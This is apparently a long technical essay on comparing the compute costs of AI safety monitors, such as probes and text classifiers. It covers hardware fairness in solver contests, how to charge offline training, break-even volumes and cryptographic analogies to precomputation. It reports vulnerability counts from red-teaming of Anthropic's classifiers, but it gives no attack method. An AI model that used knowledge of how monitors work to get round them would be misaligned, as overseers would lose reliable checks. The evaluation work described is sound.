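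### What solver contests do

Contests for SAT solvers have dealt with this problem for much longer. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, or proves that none exist. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) traces the contests back to 1992.

For the 2026 main track, SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* names the computing cluster and its Intel processor, and limits each solver to 5,000 seconds and 32 GB of memory per problem. Solvers are ranked by PAR-2, the average running time with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit, so a lower score is better. A solver that finishes one problem in 1,000 seconds and fails on another scores (1,000 + 10,000) ÷ 2 = 5,500.

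Solvers that use many processor cores compete separately. KIT (2026), the German institute whose researchers wrote the winning parallel solver, lists the results:

| Track | Time limit | Core-seconds allowed | Problems solved by winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 core | 5,000 s | 5,000 | 276 |
| 32 cores | 1,000 s | 32,000 | 300 |
| 800 cores | 200 s | 160,000 | 301 |

The 800-core winner could use 32 times as many core-seconds as the single-core winner and solved 9% more problems. It would rank first by elapsed time and last by computing resources per problem. Separate tracks avoid having to decide how to weigh cores against elapsed time.

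The SAT Competition runs all solvers on the same hardware within a contest, but the hardware can change between contests. In 2023, it allowed up to 128 GB of memory. By 2025, it had moved to a different cluster, in Munich, and cut the memory to 30 GB. The time limit was 5,000 seconds in both years, but solvers can do different amounts of computing in that time on different clusters. To measure progress between years, the organisers would need to rerun old solvers on the new cluster.

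Even on one machine, programs can slow each other down. CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* describes how the organisers of the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, a contest for a related kind of problem, measured this effect. They ran between 1 and 64 copies of a solver on one computer and decided to accept a slowdown of up to 10%. Times barely changed with 16 copies, but some solvers exceeded the limit with 32, so the contest ran 16. Each computer ran copies of only one solver at a time, so no entrant could slow down a rival.

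That contest counts only the processor time a solver uses, excluding time spent waiting for a disk. This protects entrants from faults in the organisers' equipment, but if a monitor holds up a user while it waits for data, evaluators should count the delay. Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, in *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, report that organisers of such contests often maintain their own computers, because shared research clusters don't yet give stable and repeatable running times. Evaluators who rent cloud machines to test safety methods should probably repeat their runs for the same reason.

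### Conversion in practice

Organisers don't always have the resources to run everything centrally. A 2022 contest in vehicle routing, which means finding the shortest set of delivery routes, used conversion in the first round and a fixed machine in the final. In the first round, according to DIMACS's *Capacitated VRP*, entrants ran their solvers on their own computers under a control program that the organisers supplied. The program checked each solution, recorded when it arrived and stopped the solver at the time limit.

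The organisers gave each registered computer a fixed rating from PassMark, a commercial speed test, and entrants had to use that rating in their runs. With such ratings, a computer rated 3,000 could get 40 minutes if one rated 2,000 gets an hour. For the final, the eight best teams installed their solvers on the organisers' machines.

DIMACS's *CVRP Competition Updates* (2022) shows that the first two and last two of the eight finalists kept their places between rounds, while one team rose from sixth to third. Hardware may have contributed to these changes, but the final also used 100 new problems, so we can't tell from the results how accurate the conversion was. To test that, the organisers would have had to rerun the first-round problems on their own machines. Under this arrangement, a bad conversion could wrongly keep a team out of the final but couldn't decide the winner.

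### Does a fixed machine favour the methods that suit it?

Dahl and colleagues acknowledge one problem with benchmarking on a single machine. Its memory limits the tests to a narrow range of batch sizes, and the ranking of algorithms might change outside that range. They suggest that later versions of their benchmark could have several "weight classes" of hardware.

The bias doesn't harm a company choosing a monitor if the test machine resembles the company's own. A company that owns chip B should buy Q, even though Q does badly on chip A. But a researcher who wants to know whether Q is the better idea can't rely on one chip. The best practical test is probably to run the leading methods and a common baseline on a second, clearly different machine. If the ranking stays the same, the researcher can be more confident in the result. If it changes, as it would for P and Q, the researcher should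 publish both rankings instead of averaging them.

Weak evidence suggests that rankings stay the same when the hardware changes. Schedule-Free AdamW won AlgoPerf's contest for self-tuning methods on the V100s, and an updated version won on the A100s. The evidence is weak because both GPUs come from the same company, and the entries, time limits and workloads also changed.

Some apparent bias also comes from unfinished engineering. A method may be slow on a new chip because its developers haven't yet written good code for that chip. JAX and PyTorch differed widely in speed on several workloads until somebody optimized the slower version. An evaluator should let each team adapt its code to the test machine before the official run, with the same limits for every team.

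### When nobody outside can see the hardware

Many monitors call a commercial model through an API, which sends text to the seller's computers and returns an answer. The customer usually doesn't know which chips the seller uses, how many requests share them or what number format the model runs in, and the seller may change any of these without notice. None of the three remedies is fully available, because the evaluator can't move the model to a chosen machine and can't calculate its FLOPs without knowing its size.

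A team using such a monitor can still report the calls, tokens and dated prices recommended in the previous section, as well as the exact model version and any failed calls it repeated. If delay matters, the team can also measure the time from sending a request to receiving the answer, and state where and when it measured this and how many requests it sent at once. That time includes network delay and any queue at the seller, so the slowest 5% of requests are worth reporting alongside the median.

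Comparing the monitor with a reference task makes these times more useful. The team can send a fixed, simple prompt to the same model, alternating with the monitor's requests. Suppose the monitor takes 4 seconds and the reference takes 2 at a quiet hour, and they take 6 and 3 seconds at a busy hour. The ratio is 2 in both cases, which makes it more informative than either time alone. This is a form of calibration and has the same weakness, since a busy server might slow long answers more than short ones and so change the ratio.

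When a monitor runs on an API model whose size is unpublished, its FLOPs can only be estimated as a range. If outsiders think the model uses between 10 and 100 billion parameters per token, a monitor that processes 1,000 tokens uses between 2 × 10^13 and 2 × 10^14 FLOPs. That estimate is precise enough to compare the monitor with one that uses a thousand times less compute, but not with one that uses half as much. Under a strict FLOP limit, an evaluator could charge the top of the range or put API-based monitors in a separate class with a budget in tokens or dollars. A separate class seems fairer when the seller won't publish the model's size, since the team being tested has no way to narrow the range.

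## Who should pay for work done before the test?

The timings and counts in the previous section start when a finished method receives its first query, so they leave out the compute used offline. Including it can make the total thousands of times higher, a much bigger difference than the choice of chip or software usually makes.

### Break-even volume

Let F be a method's offline cost, q its marginal cost and n the number of times someone uses it. Then

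total cost = F + nq

cost per use = F/n + q

The cost per use is the amortized cost, which approaches q as n grows. Suppose method A has a higher offline cost than method B but a lower marginal cost. Setting their totals equal gives

break-even volume = (F_A − F_B) ÷ (q_B − q_A)

B is cheaper below this volume and A is cheaper above it.

For example, a company wants to guard a model with 32 billion parameters. It can train a probe on the model's internal states or use an existing text monitor with 8 billion parameters. To train the probe, it passes 100,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each through the large model:

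F = 100,000 × 1,000 × 2 × (32 × 10^9) = 6.4 × 10^18 FLOPs

The text monitor uses 1.6 × 10^13 FLOPs per 1,000-token query. If it uses no offline compute and the probe's compute per query is negligible, the monitor's total compute matches the probe's 6.4 × 10^18 offline FLOPs after 6.4 × 10^18 ÷ 1.6 × 10^13 = 400,000 queries.

| Queries | Probe, total FLOPs | Text monitor, total FLOPs | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
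| 5,000 (a benchmark) | 6.4 × 10^18 | 8 × 10^16 | Text monitor, 80 times |
| 400,000 | 6.4 × 10^18 | 6.4 × 10^18 | Equal |
| 1 billion | 6.4 × 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^22 | Probe, 2,500 times |

When the training texts are about as long as the queries, the break-even volume is the number of training texts multiplied by the ratio of the model sizes, here 100,000 × 32/8.

The probe does add very little compute per query. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on the classifiers that guard Anthropic's models, calculate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 FLOPs per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Running the probe on a billion queries of 1,000 tokens would add only 6% to the 6.4 × 10^18 FLOPs of training. This assumes that the compute used to produce the protected model's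 internal states is not charged to the probe, which the section on cached and shared work examines.

### What the example left out

Nearly all the offline compute for a probe goes into producing the internal states, because fitting the probe to them takes little. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running probes inside live models, describes training a probe on 2,000 online comments with the small language model GPT-2. Each run took about four minutes on a laptop, almost all of it spent collecting the states.

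A paper that counts only the fitting can therefore report very little training compute. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which uses probes to stop AI agents from leaking private information, reports 2.47 billion FLOPs for training one probe, but this covers only fitting the probe to stored states. The training set had about 11,200 prompts, and the model had 7 billion parameters. If each prompt was 100 tokens long, producing the states took about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOPs, or six million times the reported figure. The paper compares the probe with Llama Guard 4, a text monitor that uses 2.67 × 10^12 FLOPs per prompt. The probe uses less total compute from the first prompt if only the reported training figure is counted, but breaks even after about 5,900 prompts if producing the states is included.

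How a team trains the probe also affects F. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute the states during training than to save and reload them. Doing this for three passes over the 100,000 texts would triple F and raise the break-even volume to 1.2 million queries, even though training might finish sooner. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the training data. Using a quarter of the texts in the worked example would cut the break-even volume to 100,000 queries.

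Labelling can also take a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues took their labels from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, the same model whose states the probe read. If a 32-billion-parameter model labelled the texts in the example, the compute it used to read them would double the probe's offline total. They could have skipped this step, since the labels that came with their synthetic data worked about as well.

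The worked example also treated the text monitor's own training as free. *NeuroFilter* leaves Llama Guard 4's training cost blank because it is proprietary. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of probes and text monitors, estimates from public information that developers used between 10,000 and 100,000 labelled examples. If each had 1,000 tokens, one training pass over the larger number would take

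6 × (8 × 10^9) × 100,000 × 1,000 = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOPs

Including this lowers the break-even volume from 400,000 queries to 100,000. On the 5,000-query benchmark, the probe looks about 1.3 times as expensive as the text monitor instead of 80 times. With two training passes, the text monitor's offline cost would exceed the probe's, and the probe would be cheaper at any volume. With only 10,000 examples and one pass, the break-even volume would be 370,000 queries. So the uncertainty about the text monitor's training could change which method is cheaper at moderate volumes, but not at a billion queries.

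### Work that everyone inherits

The estimate above covers only the training that turned a general model into a safety monitor. If the general model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, that training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOPs, 75,000 times as many as training the probe. Charging for it would make any difference in compute between the two safety methods negligible.

It makes sense to exempt an asset if it would exist without the safety method and every participant can use it on the same terms. A public base model qualifies, and ARC Prize, a reasoning competition discussed below, also exempts pretraining. The protected model qualifies too if every method has to guard the same one. But running 100,000 training texts through the protected model is specific to the probe, so that compute should be charged to the probe.

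Llama Guard 3 is harder to classify because its developers trained it for safety but anyone can download it. In a contest, the organisers can reasonably treat its training as free for everyone. A paper claiming that text monitors are more efficient than probes should count Llama Guard 3's safety training, because the monitor wouldn't work as well without it.

Private assets fail the test of equal access. In one of their systems, Cunningham and colleagues built the first classifier from an internal Anthropic model about a third the size of the one used for the second classifier. Outside teams can't start from the same internal model, so comparing their methods with this system partly measures who has access to better models.

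Newer base models can also make a safety method look more efficient than it is. That same system screens all traffic with the small classifier and sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. It cut computing costs by a factor of 5.4 compared with a single older classifier. But Cunningham and colleagues report that the updated larger classifier alone would have cut costs by a factor of 3, because of a newer model and faster serving. The two-stage design therefore accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, which is the relevant number for someone who already has the newer model.

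If public assets are exempt, a team could train a monitor with a lot of compute, publish it the day before the contest and claim the exemption. Organisers can prevent this by exempting only assets that were available before the contest was announced.

### Four ways to charge

Once the evaluator knows which work belongs to a method, they can charge for it in four common ways. The table applies each one to the example, using 4.8 × 10^18 FLOPs for the text monitor's safety training.

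| Rule | Probe, FLOPs per query | Text monitor, FLOPs per query | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore F | 3.8 × 10^8 | 1.6 × 10^13 | Probe |
| Charge F in full to a 5,000-query test | 1.3 × 10^15 | 9.8 × 10^14 | Text monitor |
| Divide F by a declared n of 1 billion | 6.8 × 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^13 | Probe |
| Report a curve over n | falls as n grows | falls as n grows | Text monitor up to 100,000 queries, then probe |

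**Ignoring F** suits a company that already has both monitors and only needs to decide which to run. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a study of probes and text monitors, explicitly uses this rule. It charges text monitors for a full forward pass and probes only for the small calculation on top of the protected model. In a contest, though, the rule rewards teams for doing as much work as possible before the test. At the extreme, a team could store the answer to every likely query in a lookup table, a problem the next section discusses.

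Comparing marginal costs can also produce large ratios that few users would see in their total bill. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that its probes beat language models at over 10,000 times lower cost, which is probably a ratio of marginal costs. In the worked example, the ratio of total costs would reach 10,000 only after about 5 billion queries.

**Charging F in full** is right for a one-off job, such as auditing 5,000 stored transcripts before a model's release. On a benchmark, it makes the result depend on the size of the test set. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes for models with up to 30 billion parameters on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts with 86,800 training examples but only 1,700 test examples. If an evaluator charged all the training to those 1,700 tests, the probes' compute per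 query would look very high, and a test set ten times larger would reduce it nearly tenfold. Oldfield and colleagues point out that text monitors, by contrast, use a lot of compute after deployment, because a separate language model has to read every request even though most are harmless.

**Dividing F by a declared n** gives a single number, which is realistic if n is. **Reporting a curve** avoids choosing n. The evaluator publishes F and q for each method, and readers look up the cost at their own volume. But a curve doesn't always produce a winner, which a leaderboard or prize committee may need. The evaluator also still has to check what each team included in F, because a curve can't correct a false F.

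The curve seems the best choice for most published comparisons of safety methods, because it requires only two numbers per method and readers can use them to apply the other three rules.

### Who chooses n?

If participants declare n themselves, they have a strong incentive to exaggerate it unless somebody later checks the real number. Suppose a contest limits monitors to 10^12 FLOPs per query. A team that declares the million uses it expects has an amortized compute of 6.4 × 10^12 FLOPs per query and fails. If it declares 10 million uses, the figure drops to 6.4 × 10^11 and it passes with the same probe. A team that used ten times as much training compute could pass by declaring 100 million.

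An evaluator can prevent this by setting the same n for everyone, but then that choice can decide the result. In the table's example, the text monitor wins at 50,000 queries and the probe wins at 500,000. Records of past traffic would be a better basis for n than a guess. Without them, the evaluator could show the ranking at several volumes, such as ten thousand, a million and a billion queries.

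Even an honest team can overestimate n by counting all of a company's traffic when the method covers only part of it. *NeuroFilter* trained separate probes to protect private information in insurance conversations and in scheduling. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns in the model's states. A general harmfulness probe never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance prompts, where guessing would give 50%. If a company needs ten specialised probes and each one handles 40,000 queries, it has 400,000 queries in total but pays for training ten times.

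The marginal compute per query also depends on the kind of traffic. In Anthropic's latest system, a probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. During a month of real traffic, it passed on about 5.5%. If the larger classifier used 1.6 × 10^13 FLOPs per query, its average across all traffic would be about 9 × 10^11. On a benchmark where half the queries are harmful, a good probe would pass on at least half of them, and the average would be about nine times higher. Measuring on such a benchmark would badly overstate the compute a company would use in ordinary operation.

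### Retraining shortens the period of use

The right n counts only the queries a method handles before its developers have to train it again:

n = queries per day × days until retraining

At 10,000 queries a day, the probe in the original example takes 40 days to reach its break-even volume of 400,000 queries. If the company updates the protected model every month, the probe handles only 300,000 queries before it needs retraining, and the text monitor stays cheaper. At a million queries a day, the probe breaks even in under ten hours, so monthly retraining hardly matters.

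Model updates affect probes more than text monitors, because a probe depends on one model's internal states. When *NeuroFilter* tested probes from a base model on a version with further training, accuracy fell at most layers, although probes at several later layers still worked well. The paper recommends retraining probes after such changes. A company can reuse its texts and labels, but it has to run the texts through the new model, so it pays most of the original cost again. A text monitor can keep working when the protected model changes, and a company can spread the monitor's training cost over several protected models.

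New attacks can force developers to retrain either kind of monitor. Cunningham and colleagues began their redesign after testers found two types of attack that got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers. They write that regular testing by people remains essential because automated tests can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases. If the protected model hasn't changed and the company has kept the old states, adding 5,000 new attack examples to the probe's training set takes 3.2 × 10^17 FLOPs, which is 5% of the original training compute, or as much as 20,000 text-monitor queries. Anyone reporting a monitor's compute use should therefore state how often its developers expect to update it and how much of F each update requires.

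### Moving work from the test to the preparation

Some methods do more work in advance so that they can answer faster later. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had language models study the background to a problem before the question arrived. The models wrote down inferences that might be useful, then used these notes to answer the question. On two sets of mathematics problems, the notes let models reach the same accuracy with about a fifth of the usual tokens at test time.

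The notes helped OpenAI's o1 model only a little. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did slightly better without them when the test-time budget was large, perhaps because the notes contained irrelevant material. On a software task, the notes cut test-time token use by up to a third. The notes helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background.

Writing the notes takes compute too, so Lin and colleagues also measured the average cost per question when several questions shared the same background. With ten questions, it fell by a factor of up to 2.5. But they counted each token at test time as ten times as expensive as one written in advance, reasoning that fast responses need more expensive computing.

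That weighting may decide whether the method saves anything. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens and an answer with notes takes 200. With test-time tokens ten times as expensive, a 2.5-fold saving over ten questions would leave room for 20,000 tokens of notes:

without notes: 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 per question

with notes: 10 × 200 + 20,000/10 = 4,000 per question

If all tokens cost the same, the average is 1,000 without notes and 2,200 with them. The break-even volume is 2.5 questions at the weighted price and 25 at the equal price. These numbers only illustrate the effect, because they combine the paper's two main results, which come from different experiments. Using the lower price for advance work is reasonable for a company with idle chips at night, but not for a researcher asking which method needs less computation.

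The researchers also chose the number of questions. They had another model write about ten extra questions for each background, which probably made the questions more alike than real users' questions would be. A monitor could use the same technique by studying an agent's instructions and code once before checking hundreds of its actions. That might be enough actions to justify the notes.

Zhai and colleagues offer a different kind of example, in which a cheap program learns to imitate an expensive decision. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted to decide how many times a model should attempt each mathematics question before taking a majority vote. Extra attempts are wasted on questions that the model always or never gets right. The researchers collected 48 answers to each of 200 questions and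 estimated the accuracy with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 attempts. For each question, they chose the number b that maximised

accuracy(b) − λ × cost(b)

Here λ is a penalty on compute, and they adjusted λ until the average number of attempts met the budget. They then trained a small classifier to predict these choices, mostly from simple features such as a question's length.

The classifier trains in under a second, and the paper reports that running it takes less than 1% of the compute used for answering. But collecting the answers to train it took 200 × 48 = 9,600 calls for each combination of model and dataset. The test budgets of 1.5 to 3 calls per question did not include these calls. Spread over 1,000 new questions, they would add 9.6 calls to each. To add no more than 10% to a two-call budget, the classifier would have to be used on at least 48,000 questions. Training could use fewer calls,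 since the classifier still beat a fixed number of attempts when Zhai and colleagues trained it on a quarter of the data or less.

The reported relative improvement is up to 12.8%, from 49.1% to 55.4% accuracy with a limit of three calls. This comparison favors the classifier because the fixed method could use only 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts, so it made two calls per question while the classifier averaged 2.58. Random allocation reached 51.5% with an average of 2.98 calls, and the classifier's relative improvement over that is about 8%.

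It is also unclear which inputs the classifier used. The main list includes an uncertainty estimate that requires running the language model. A later analysis also lists the model's accuracy on a single attempt, which nobody could know for a new question without having the answer. If the classifier used that accuracy, it would do worse on new questions than the results suggest.

### What companies disclose about deployed classifiers

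Anthropic publishes the running cost of its Constitutional Classifiers in some detail. These are safety classifiers trained on synthetic examples that follow written rules about allowed and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation increased compute costs by 23.7%, while its successor adds roughly 1%. Cunningham and colleagues give the costs relative to their own version of the first generation:

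| System | Relative running cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier reading both sides | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

The two sources are roughly consistent, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. However, the 1% figure is based on guarding Claude Opus 4.0, while the month of real traffic came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a model that needs a third as much compute to run, the same classifiers would add about 3%.

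Using less compute doesn't seem to have weakened the protection. The latest system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but one or two discoveries are too few to show that it is safer than the single classifier. The testing rules also changed between systems.

Neither source reports how much compute training used. Cunningham and colleagues describe the offline work, which included generating synthetic data, training several classifiers, labelling examples with a larger model and comparing many versions of the probe. They don't give the compute for any of these steps or the size of the dataset. The sizes of the Claude models are also unpublished, so outsiders can't use the training formula to make even a rough estimate.

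This gap matters most to a smaller company that wants to build a similar system. The company can see that a probe followed by a classifier is cheap to run, but it can't tell whether recovering the cost of training them would take a hundred thousand queries or a hundred million.

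## What do complexity theory and cryptography say about free precomputation?

Depending on the convention, computer scientists report work done in advance separately, spread it over later work, or ignore it. Each convention corresponds to a charging rule for safety methods, and cryptographers have identified problems that arise when a definition leaves out the advance work.

### Three numbers instead of one

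A data structure organises stored information so that a program can answer questions about it quickly. Researchers who design data structures usually report preprocessing time, storage and query time separately, because how much each one matters depends on who will use the structure and how often.

Suppose a program holds a list of a million numbers, and users can ask for the sum of any stretch of it, such as the 300th through the 9,000th.

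| Method | Preprocessing | Numbers stored | Work per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the stretch each time | None | 1 million | Up to 1 million additions |
| Store running totals | 1 million additions | 1 million | 1 subtraction |
| Store every possible answer | 500 billion additions | 500 billion | 1 lookup |

The last method ranks first on query time alone, but only by a single subtraction. Anyone who sees all three columns would choose the running totals. The curve recommended in the previous section uses only the offline cost F and the marginal cost q, so it would not show the difference in storage.

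### Amortized analysis is a guarantee

In computer science, amortized analysis puts an upper bound on the total compute used by a whole sequence of operations, even if some of them use a lot of it. This is stricter than dividing F by an expected number of uses.

A standard example is a list that grows in a fixed block of memory. When the block is full, the program takes a block twice as large and copies everything across. Adding the 1,025th item to a full block of 1,024 therefore takes 1,025 writes. But the total for all 1,025 items, starting from a block with room for one, is

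1,025 + (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 3,072 writes

which is just under three per item. The average stays below three wherever the program stops, because each expensive copy comes only after enough cheap additions to pay for it.

Dividing F by n has no such guarantee, because F is spent up front and the expected uses may never happen. A team that plans for a million queries but gets 5,000 ends up with 200 times the planned offline cost per query.

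By delaying the probe's training, a company can guarantee that it uses at most about twice the compute of the more efficient option, without forecasting n. In the earlier example, the probe and the text monitor had the same total compute at 400,000 queries. The company could run the text monitor for the first 400,000 queries and train the probe only if traffic continues. If traffic stops earlier, the company has used the monitor that needed less compute. If traffic continues, it uses about 1.28 × 10^19 FLOPs, twice what it would have used by training the probe at the start. This assumes that the two monitors protect equally well.

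### Free advice

Complexity theory studies how much computation problems need. Theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They also study algorithms that are given a stored string, called advice, and they don't count the computation needed to find it, however much that is.

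The class P/poly contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a polynomial amount of advice. More exactly, a problem is in P/poly if there are an algorithm M, a polynomial p and advice strings a_0, a_1, a_2, … such that, for every input x of length n,

- a_n has at most p(n) bits, and
- M, given x and a_n, answers correctly within p(n) steps.

The advice may depend only on the length of the input. The advice strings must exist, but the definition doesn't require that anyone can find them.

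Free advice makes some undecidable problems easy. No algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose we number all programs and represent the question about program n by a string of n ones. The problem is still undecidable, but there is only one question of each length, so the algorithm can answer it by outputting a single bit of advice. The problem is therefore in P/poly, even though no algorithm could produce all the advice bits.

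The limit on length still rules out storing an answer for every input. A table with a one-bit answer for each of the 2^100 possible 100-bit inputs would need about 10^30 bits. Such tables grow exponentially with input length, so they don't qualify as advice. Charging for storage therefore restricts what free preparation can do, but not how much work goes into choosing the stored bits.

A monitor's trained parameters resemble advice, because its developers fix them before any query arrives and use them for every query. A rule that ignores F treats them as free. On a fixed public benchmark, even a strict storage limit does little to stop a method from storing the answers, since the answers to 5,000 yes-or-no questions in a known order fit in 625 bytes. A held-out test prevents this because participants can't see it before they fix their method.

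Theorists have good reason to allow free advice, because it makes a proof of hardness stronger. If a problem is provably hard even with advice, no amount of training or table-building will make it easy. But free advice can distort a comparison between two methods, because one may benefit from it much more than the other.

### Hellman's trade-off

In a classic example from cryptography, the precomputation, storage and work per target are all easy to calculate. Suppose a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and has N possible inputs. Someone who sees an output and wants the input can try inputs one at a time, which takes N/2 steps on average. Or they can compute all N outputs beforehand and store them in a table, after which each target takes one lookup.

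Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, found a compromise. The preparer picks a starting value, applies the function repeatedly to produce a chain of t values, and stores only the first and last in a table. To find the input for a target, the searcher applies the function repeatedly, starting from the target, until it reaches a stored endpoint, then recomputes that chain from its start.

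One table can't cover everything, because two chains that reach the same value are identical from then on. Hellman calculated that enlarging a table of m chains brings little benefit once m × t² reaches N, at which point about 80% of the values in it are distinct. The preparer then starts new tables, each with a slightly altered version of the function.

For N = 2^60, take 2^20 tables, each with 2^20 chains of 2^20 values. Ignoring constants,

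preparation: 2^20 × 2^20 × 2^20 = 2^60 steps

storage: 2^20 × 2^20 = 2^40 entries

each target: 2^20 × 2^20 = 2^40 steps

With two 60-bit values per entry, the tables take about 16 terabytes.

| Targets | Exhaustive search, average steps | Hellman's method, steps including preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^59 | 2^60 + 2^40 |
| 2 | 2^60 | 2^60 + 2^41 |
| 3 | 1.5 × 2^60 | 2^60 + 3 × 2^40 |
| About 1 million (2^20) | 2^79 | 2^61 |

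Including preparation, Hellman's method takes twice as many steps as exhaustive search for one target. It takes very slightly more steps than exhaustive search for two targets and fewer for three or more. If an evaluator counted only the steps after preparation, Hellman's method would look 500,000 times faster even for a single target.

Hellman left the preparation out of his formula because it could happen "at the cryptanalyst's leisure". But he checked that it was feasible for DES, an encryption standard of the time with 56-bit keys. He designed a machine costing about $4 million that could prepare the tables in roughly a year and then find 100 keys a day. If it ran at that rate for five years, each key would cost about $25, compared with an estimated $5,000 by exhaustive search. The $25 includes most of the preparation, because the same machine builds the tables and Hellman spread its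 whole cost over the keys. The price also depends on demand, and would rise to about $2,500 if there were only one key to find per day.

Counting steps also leaves out the cost of memory. Suppose someone spends the money for the 2^40 table entries on processors instead, and for simplicity a processor costs no more than an entry. The processors would finish an exhaustive search in about 2^19 steps each, while Hellman's method needs 2^40 steps for its first target even after the preparation. Exhaustive search would still be faster if a processor cost a thousand times as much as an entry. Amirazizi and Hellman (1988), in *Time-Memory-Processor Trade-offs*, concluded that the usual time-memory trade-offs have no asymptotic advantage over exhaustive search, meaning no advantage that grows with the size of the problem. They proposed letting many processors share one large memory, so that a machine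 costing twice as much would find solutions four times as fast.

### Attacks that exist but that nobody can find

*Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) is the most detailed study of free precomputation. It examines a quantitative definition of security that cryptographers commonly use, under which a system has a security level of 2^128 if no algorithm that takes less than about 2^128 time can break it with high probability. This definition counts the time needed to run an attack but not the time needed to find it.

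In 1994, the cryptographers Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway measured an attack by its number of steps. This early version of the definition had an obvious flaw, because it didn't count the size of the program. In slides for a talk on their paper, Bernstein and Lange illustrate the problem with a short program that stores the first eight digits of pi and finds any of them in four steps by following yes-or-no branches. A program of the same kind could store every answer to a cryptographic problem and find the right one in a few hundred steps.

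Bellare and his co-authors corrected this in 2000 by adding the program's length to its running time, which they expected to eliminate such cases. Because this measure includes storage, a program with 2^128 stored answers has a total of at least 2^128, however quickly it looks them up.

Bernstein and Lange showed that adding an attack's length to its running time doesn't account for the work of precomputation. One of their examples is P-256, a standard elliptic curve used to protect internet connections. The best attack they knew of without precomputation took about 2^128 steps. They described another that takes about 2^86 steps using a table of about 2^85 entries, built from chains much like Hellman's. Adding the table's length hardly changes the total, so the security level of P-256 is about 2^86 by the standard definition. But building the table takes about 2^170 steps, so the whole attack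 takes 2^42 times as many steps as the ordinary one.

Bernstein and Lange consider sharing the preparation across 2^40 targets, about a trillion. Running the attack on all of them takes 2^125 steps in total, but the preparation still adds 2^130 steps per target, more than attacking each one separately without preparation. The preparation would break even at about 2^42 targets, and known methods for attacking many targets together would raise that number. A claim that the preparation "can be amortized" therefore needs to include a realistic number of uses.

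### Why a cautious estimate can still do harm

If free preparation lowered every security level by the same factor, users could simply correct for it. Bernstein and Lange found that the distortion varies from system to system:

| System | Usual estimate in 2013 | Standard definition, with free preparation |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128, a cipher | 2^128 | About 2^86 |
| P-256, an elliptic curve | 2^128 | About 2^86 |
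| RSA-3072, based on factoring | 2^128 | About 2^125 |

When precomputation is free, the exponent for elliptic curves falls by a factor of 1.5, from 128 to about 85. For RSA, the exponent in the formula for the computation an attack needs falls by a factor of only 1.16, from 1.90 to 1.64. That formula describes growth as keys get very large, and the drop at 3,072 bits is even smaller. These figures show how a definition can change a comparison. They are not estimates of the systems' current security, and Bernstein and Lange stressed even in 2013 that the attacks posed no risk to users.

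Underestimating security can harm users who don't have the resources for larger keys, because they have to trade one protection against another. Bernstein and Lange give the example of DSA, a signature system with two adjustable sizes. A user has just enough resources for sizes of 3,072 and 256 bits, which were commonly recommended. The standard definition makes the smaller size look weak because of an attack whose preparation it doesn't count. To balance the two apparent weaknesses with the same total resources, the user would move to about 2,705 and 330 bits. This change makes the system several bits weaker once the preparation is counted.

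An evaluator who ignores the training of monitors could mislead a buyer with a fixed budget in the same way.

### Four possible repairs

Bernstein and Lange analysed four changes to the definition and recommended two of them.

Bernstein and Lange rejected **counting logic gates**, which would measure an attack by the size of an equivalent circuit, because it hardly penalises the attacks' stored tables. The option seemed promising because looking up entries in a large table one at a time takes many gates, but the attacks can do their lookups in large batches, which a circuit handles efficiently by sorting.

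**Multiplying chip area by time** counts hardware for as long as the computation occupies it. A table of 2^85 entries needs an area of at least about 2^85, so holding it for 2^85 steps gives a product of about 2^170, much more than the 2^128 of the ordinary attack. Running many searches in parallel on the same chip uses the area better, but only brings the product back to about 2^128. The preparation therefore gives no real advantage, even though this measure doesn't count it. Bernstein and Lange recommended this measure, which leaves one exception, for cipher attacks with a very low chance of success.

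**Constructivity** accounts for the computation needed to find an attack. An attack A counts only if a small program B can print A using a limited amount of computation. The size limit keeps B from simply containing a copy of A, and the computation limit keeps B from doing an enormous search. The size limit alone would not be enough, because a small program can describe all the precomputation for P-256, which would take 2^170 steps to carry out. A chip with billions of identical units for trying keys still counts, because its design is so regular that a small program can print it with little computation. Bernstein and Lange also recommended constructivity.

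**Uniformity** would require one algorithm to work against a whole family of systems, so that nobody could prepare for a single member. Bernstein and Lange rejected this because people use particular systems. A result about the whole RSA family doesn't give a security level for RSA-3072, and cryptanalysts have little reason to study 2^128 variants of AES that nobody uses.

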